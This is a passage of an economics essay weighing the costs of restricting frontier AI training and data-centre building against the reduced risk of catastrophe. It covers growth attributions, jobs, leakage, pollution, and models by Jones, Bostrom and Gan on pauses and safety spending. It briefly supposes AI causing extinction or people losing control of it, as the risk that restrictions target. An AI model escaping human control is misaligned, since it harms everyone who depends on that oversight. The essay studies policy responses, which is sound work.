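Shearing expected more harm in economies that supply the equipment, particularly Taiwan and Korea. In the example, half of the $300 billion is lost sales for foreign producers. Taiwan's economy is about a thirtieth the size of America's, so the same dollar loss would be about thirty times as large relative to its output. Subtracting imports is right for estimating the national cost, but a worldwide estimate has to include them.

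Falling share prices could add to the loss, because people who feel poorer spend less. Knightley assumes that Americans spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If the same holds for losses, the $20 trillion fall in share prices that McCluskey predicts would eventually reduce spending by $300 billion, as much as the cut in investment.

### The services that the equipment would have provided

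The $75 billion covers only the year of the cut, but the equipment would have kept producing services afterwards. For $300 billion, companies could install about 67,000 of the racks that Carpinelli and colleagues describe. Cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, so the racks might bring in $440 billion to $670 billion a year.

That range is probably far too high for an expansion this large, because the rents reflect a shortage that the new racks would relieve. The high rents also raise a doubt about the original $300 billion, because if running trained models for customers pays this well, companies would keep building many of these data centres even under a cap on training.

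Adding the lost services to the lost investment overstates what people lose, because the investment is money spent to get the services. An estimate based on AI's future contribution to output already includes the services, so adding them would count them twice.

### AI investment's share of growth

Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, and that growth without them would have been 0.1% a year. Knightley's broadest measure puts the share at 50% for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure means that growth would vanish or halve without AI.

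A contribution to growth measures the change in spending, not its level. If AI investment rises from $600 billion to $900 billion, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If it stays at $900 billion the next year, it adds nothing. Furman's categories made up only 4% of GDP, but a small sector that grows quickly can account for most of the growth when the rest of the economy is barely growing.

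The shares of growth attributed to different sectors can also add up to more than 100%. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of growth in the same six months to consumer spending. Adding Furman's 92% gives a total of nearly 160%, which is possible because other parts of the calculation, including imports, reduced growth.

Estimates that subtract imports are much lower. TD Securities, a Canadian investment bank, put AI's net contribution to growth in 2025 at about zero, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*.

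| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
| TD Securities | 2025 | Yes | About 0% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley, broadest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrowest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

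How imports are treated can determine whether the estimated net effect of AI investment on growth is positive or negative. For the last quarter of 2025, TD Securities and Soto and colleagues both estimate that AI investment added about 0.7 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. TD Securities subtracts 1.3 points for imported computers and semiconductors, which leaves a net loss of 0.6 points. Soto and colleagues subtract 0.61 points for imported computers and parts, after reducing the figure to exclude consumer goods, which leaves a small net gain.

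All of these estimates also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Knightley lowers the 36% to about a third for this reason. An analysis by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, but the economist told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum.

None of the estimates accounts for what the freed resources would have produced elsewhere. If other sectors would have made up half of the third of growth that Knightley attributes to the boom, only about a sixth of growth depended on it.

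Writers often omit these qualifications. Wells repeats the 92% as the share of "AI investments" and says they contribute more to economic activity than consumer spending. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so that can be true only of growth. The White House Council of Economic Advisers notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It suggests that this rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's long-run effect, such as Acemoglu's. But half a year at that rate raises GDP by only 0.65%, and Acemoglu was forecasting gains from using AI, not spending on the equipment.

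### Jobs

Claims about jobs also need to be converted from gross to net. The data-centre industry has warned that a moratorium would cost hundreds of thousands of jobs. That number is plausible as a count of the people who work on data centres now. In October, companies were spending a record $105.2 billion a year on building them, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*. If every $250,000 of building work employs one person for a year, that spending employs about 420,000 people.

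Most workers who build data centres would probably find other work, since builders are scarce. Construction firms of all kinds added only 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, which suggests that many of the people building data centres came from other projects. A sudden ban would still hurt towns where one large site employs much of the workforce.

The number of permanent jobs is far smaller. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compare places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Their study covers about 1,500 data centres and 52 cancelled projects. Companies tend to choose areas that are already growing, so a comparison with all other counties would count growth that was coming anyway as an effect of the data centres.

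In the ten years after a large data centre opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and by 43% in telecommunications, or about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. At that rate, 200,000 permanent jobs would require data centres in 1,000 to 2,000 more counties, and the United States has about 3,100.

Even the 100 to 200 jobs are a local gain, and some of the people who took them would otherwise have worked elsewhere. On the other hand, the data end in 2024, so they miss the largest AI campuses. Bahar and Wright have revised their results since publishing them, and their comparison group is small, with only 52 cancelled projects.

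### When activity moves abroad

Leakage raises the cost to the country that imposes a restriction and lowers the cost to the world. In a hypothetical example, a rule stops American companies from selling $100 billion a year of new AI services. If every country adopts the rule, American output and world output both fall by $100 billion. If only the United States adopts it, foreign companies supply $60 billion of the new services and take $20 billion of existing business from American firms. American output falls by $120 billion, but world output falls by only $40 billion.

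The $120 billion figure overstates the loss to American users, because they can buy the foreign services. But the worldwide cost is lower because much of the activity the restriction was meant to stop continues elsewhere, which makes the restriction less effective.

Opponents of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill argue that pausing construction would hand technological leadership to rival countries. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a broader case against the bill in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, arguing that each of its aims has a more direct remedy. Congress could make AI models safer by requiring tests, lower electricity bills by changing how electricity markets divide costs, and use the investment to build up local industry. Omaar thinks a construction freeze would only weaken the American digital economy.

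One reply to the fear of leakage is that few companies can supply AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung make most of them, and Samsung and SK Hynix, also Korean, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If Taiwan and South Korea joined the restriction, developers would have little chance of moving elsewhere.

A shortage of chips could make leakage worse if the United States acts alone. While chips are scarce, any that American data centres don't buy will go to other customers, and about half of the world's data-centre capacity is already outside the United States. An American moratorium on data centres might therefore hardly reduce the world's compute.

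### Harms avoided and transfers

Net cost also subtracts the harms that a restriction avoids. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that electricity for American data centres caused about $25 billion of pollution damage in 2025, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. About 80% of that is climate damage, valued at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the rest comes from early deaths caused by air pollution. At $50 per ton, the total falls to $10 billion.

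Halting only frontier training would avoid little of this damage, because the estimate covers all data centres, and cryptocurrency mining causes a quarter of the total. Muller attributes $3.7 billion to AI, assuming that AI uses 15% of data centres' electricity, a share that has probably grown since. Even that damage would continue if companies switched their chips from training to serving customers.

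Halting construction would avoid more damage, because the data centres planned in 2025 would cause another $21 billion a year. In the $300 billion example, the 67,000 racks would draw about 130 kilowatts each. Running constantly, they would cause about $7.5 billion of damage a year at Muller's average rate. Subtracting this lowers the middle estimate of net cost from $75 billion to about $67 billion. If the racks went to another country instead, much of the climate damage would still occur.

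Higher electricity bills are largely a transfer, which moves money from one group to another without reducing output. In a grid region that covers 13 states, the cost of power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase, about $8 billion, to data centres. Customers pay that money, but much of it goes to the owners of existing power stations, so the country as a whole loses only what the extra power costs to produce.

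Displaced workers suffer both kinds of loss. By the summer of 2026, American employers had cited AI as the reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, according to figures Knightley quotes. Suppose AI replaces 100,000 workers who each earn $60,000 a year, and does each worker's job for $20,000. The workers are unemployed for six months and then find jobs that pay $50,000.

| | First year | Each later year |
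|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | −$3.5 billion | −$1 billion |
| Employers and their customers | +$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Country as a whole | +$0.5 billion | +$3 billion |

Of the workers' $3.5 billion loss in the first year, $2.5 billion is a loss to the country, because it is output they would have produced if they had started their new jobs at once. The other $1 billion is a transfer to employers and customers. A restriction that prevented the replacement would spare the workers their losses but cost the country $0.5 billion in the first year and $3 billion a year after that. An estimate that subtracts the workers' whole $3.5 billion as a harm avoided must therefore also count the $4 billion that employers and customers would have saved.

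## Setting the cost against reduced risk

Most proposals to restrict frontier training aim to prevent a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI. To weigh that benefit against the net cost, an analyst has to express both in the same units. A restriction pays for itself when

net cost < fall in the probability of catastrophe × value of what the catastrophe would destroy

### The break-even fall in risk

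Dividing the net cost by the value at stake gives the smallest fall in probability that would justify a restriction. The table shows this threshold for a net cost of $1 trillion, about 3% of US GDP.

| What the catastrophe would destroy | Value | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of 340 million Americans, at $13.7 million each | $4.7 quadrillion | 0.02 percentage points |
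| Humanity, as valued by Richard Posner | $600 trillion | 0.17 percentage points |

The $13.7 million is the value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains how economists arrive at such numbers. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. With $10 million instead of $13.7 million, the break-even fall is 0.03 points. The American judge Posner gave the $600 trillion figure in his book *Catastrophe* (2004).

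The two valuations are hard to reconcile, since Posner's makes all of humanity worth an eighth as much as the American population. His figure comes to less than $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. Valuing all 8.2 billion people alive today at $10 million each would give $82 quadrillion and a break-even fall in risk of about 0.001 points. But economists usually value lives in poorer countries at less because people there can't pay as much for safety as Americans can, a practice many people find offensive.

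The official value also comes from choices about tiny risks. People who would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and the US could not pay $4.7 quadrillion, which is 150 years of its GDP. The method therefore works best for small changes in risk. It also gives no weight to people not yet born. Counting trillions of possible future people gives a value so large that almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any cost, so the test can no longer be used to distinguish good restrictions from bad ones.

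The fall in probability is even more uncertain. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Nobody can measure a fall as small as 0.17 percentage points, though it looks easy to achieve next to those estimates. The required fall also grows with the cost. To offset the 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP that Sytsma calculated for a ban on AI agents, the risk would have to fall by 0.8 to 1.9 points at the official value of American lives, or by 6 to 14 points at Posner's.

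### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford who studies growth, avoids putting a dollar value on humanity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how much extra consumption improves a life, which Jones describes with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

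Here u is the value of a year of life and c is consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū raises the value of being alive above zero. The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer.

Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Jones uses that ratio to set ū. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a value of 6, and no increase in consumption can raise it above 7. With γ at 1, the value has no upper limit, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to it.

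Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people run it. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, running the AI for one more year brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6%, so it is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it reaches ten times consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and they should stop.

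| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should never run the AI, whichever row they believe. Jones describes both the 1% and the 2% as completely made up. People also differ in γ and in wealth. The poor gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to accept the risk. Jones told Stanford's policy institute, SIEPR, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person (*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*).

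### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model compares never using the AI with accepting a single risk of extinction to use it permanently. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
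|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the value of a year of life is already close to its upper limit. The gain from extra years has no such limit. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate raises the value of a life from the equivalent of 50 years to 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk.

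The high cut-offs apply to a choice between using AI now and giving it up forever. They are not an argument against a temporary pause, which gives up much less. In the case with γ at 2, growth of 10% and longer lives, a person would accept a 29% risk rather than never have the AI. But if the risk today is 10%, Jones's equations imply that waiting one year breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk further.

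### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones compares the problem to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

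Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or $4.9 trillion a year at 2025's GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, although it is zero in a third of them.

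These shares are too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Consumption is $56,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. If a person's remaining life after those ten years is worth $6.8 million today, cutting risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $23,000. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in decades of consumption.

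When both are measured in years, the best amount in the main example is zero. It becomes positive when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and reaches roughly 8% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 16% at a risk of 10%. People who accept the medians from the survey of AI researchers can therefore still justify very large sums. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger, even at the lowest risks that AI experts give.

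Jones has to guess how much each dollar spent reduces AI risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that a government spending $100 billion a year on AI risk might do more harm than good, because people in the field already accuse one another of making matters worse. Platypus Economics notes that Jones wrote both papers before taking leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

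### The case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for caution even without a risk of extinction. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but might also cause great harm, and society learns over time how likely that is. If an industry can't easily abandon the technology after adopting it, adoption should start slowly and speed up as the evidence improves. They also find that when the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

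Waiting to adopt a technology can be better than adopting it now, even when adopting it now is worthwhile. A hypothetical technology would bring $2 trillion in gains but has a 20% chance of causing $5 trillion in permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $1 trillion on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful, society could adopt it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 80% of $2 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion after discounting for the delay, which is half a trillion dollars more than adopting now.

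The example depends on people learning during the wait. If they can discover the harm only by using the technology, a year's delay just postpones the gain and costs about $50 billion. The economist Joshua Gans modelled this case and found that it generally favours faster adoption. One compromise is to start with uses that are easy to reverse, such as drafting documents, before allowing AI to run a power grid.

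Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is also about using AI, whereas most proposed restrictions apply to training. OpenAI's security failures of July and September 2026 happened during testing and training, so slower adoption by customers would not have prevented them.

They also argue that companies adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds something similar for investment. In an economy with one industry, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can make people better off. But in an example with two industries, the market invests too little in one of them, so whether investment should be cut or raised depends on the details.

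### When delay lowers the risk

A delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its compute among customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). The danger in any month is

(danger of having the current model + danger of each step forward × speed of progress) × share of the danger that safety research has not yet removed

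A model in use can cause a disaster in any month, so the risk from use grows with time. Training a stronger model is risky because nobody knows its properties yet, and this risk depends on how far capabilities advance. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the training risk unchanged but increases the risk from use. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Allowing only models at least 21 months old to assist research would raise it by 16.8 points, because this rule adds the most time when models are most dangerous.

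Safety research can reverse this result because it makes every later model safer. In Gan's main scenario, a company developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. On a scale where the total danger is 1.39, a one-month pause at the start removes about 0.12 and adds only 0.002, because the current model is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

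In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company instead takes compute for safety research from customers, without slowing development. The table compares this with two delays.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Services that customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| More safety research, taken from customers' compute | 51% | 11.5% over the 18 months |
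| 7.5 months of safety research only, then development at the original pace | 8% | 4.1% over five years, 52% over the first two |
| A year of safety research only, then development with all spare compute going to safety | 2% | 13% over five years, all of them over the first two |

Both policies with a delay do much better than the one without, but in the first two years customers lose about half of the services under one delay and all of them under the other. The losses look small over five years because most of the services come late in that period.

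Compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers costs less if they can use the chips that capability research no longer needs once development is complete, because they then lose a great deal when completion is delayed. If they can't use those chips, delay costs them less, and some of the compute should come from capability research.

Gan doesn't convert lost services into dollars, but a rough conversion allows a comparison with the break-even test. If AI services were worth $1 trillion a year, losing 11.5% of them for 18 months would cost about $170 billion. To justify that cost at Posner's valuation, the policy would have to reduce risk by 0.03 percentage points. In Gan's model, it reduces risk by 24 points if the initial risk is 75%, and by 11 points, to 14%, if the initial risk is 25%. The policy would probably pass the test even if safety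 research were a hundred times less effective than Gan assumes.

Delays are less certain to pass a comparison of cost with reduced risk, because they can raise the risk. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which also judges that limits on each company's risk would cut it to 40%. Gan calculates from these two figures that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this effect. If it were about half as large, no policy in the model could keep the monthly danger below Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year.

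### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case against long delays. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure, so going without it is dangerous too.

The simplest version of the argument counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

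(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure, like Jones's cut-offs, comes from comparing launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's other models, the risk falls over time, and he uses them to work out how long to wait. When the risk is low, launching at once is usually best. When it is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves.

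Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. The argument therefore counts against an early or indefinite halt to training but supports a short pause later.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths annually. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people are not yet old. If the risk of launching is 20% today, a one-year delay breaks even in Bostrom's model when it lowers the risk to 18%. At the actual death rate, lowering it to about 19.5% would be enough.

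A restriction on training would also delay only some cures. Bostrom points out that new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world, so even very capable AI may not reduce deaths quickly. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths and a restriction delays that by one year. The delay would lead to about 6 million additional deaths, roughly the number expected from a 0.08-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction, counting only people alive today.

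Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper is about whose interests it counts. It leaves out people not yet born, who would lose far more from extinction than from a few years' delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept larger risks. Readers also objected that people want things other than a longer life, such as a good future for their children. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting longer, but added that concern for ageing parents favours a shorter wait.

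Another reader complained that Bostrom barely considers whether medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such medical progress would change the result considerably. If people expected the decline from ageing to slow by 90% within five years, it could make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would live to see it.

By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should prefer an earlier launch because they have less time left. But Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't claim that the interests of people alive today settle the question. In an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgement would have to consider other important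 factors.

### Rivals and rebound

A restriction may also do little to reduce risk if rivals keep training. In his paper on international agreements, Gan finds that some rules can lower the leading country's own risk while raising the world's. This happens with a monthly limit on risk and with a rule that only older models may assist research. Both slow the leader most near the end of development, when a rival can catch up by building systems that are very capable but less safe. Requiring minimum shares of compute to go to customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem.

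The rival in this model gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it also slows down when the leader stops. A rival that relied on its own research, with as much compute as the leader, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. The safety a country can gain by acting alone therefore depends heavily on how much its rivals copy.

Progress could also rebound when a restriction ends and developers use the chips they have accumulated. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because the rebound takes the company through the most dangerous stages more quickly. But the model assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from each step. If rapid progress is more dangerous than that,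 the rebound could cancel the benefit or make the pause harmful.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit a later one, move research into the military, or become permanent. A critic replied that these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop the growth of compute and end only when people agreed it was safe. But a government choosing a restriction can't know beforehand whether it will succeed, so it has to consider both outcomes.

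Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by half a point. On average it lowers the risk by 0.4 points, which would justify a cost of up to $2.4 trillion at Posner's valuation. If the chance of success is only 30%, the restriction raises the risk by 0.05 points on average. It would fail a cost-benefit test even if it cost nothing, and putting a higher value on human life would increase the expected loss.
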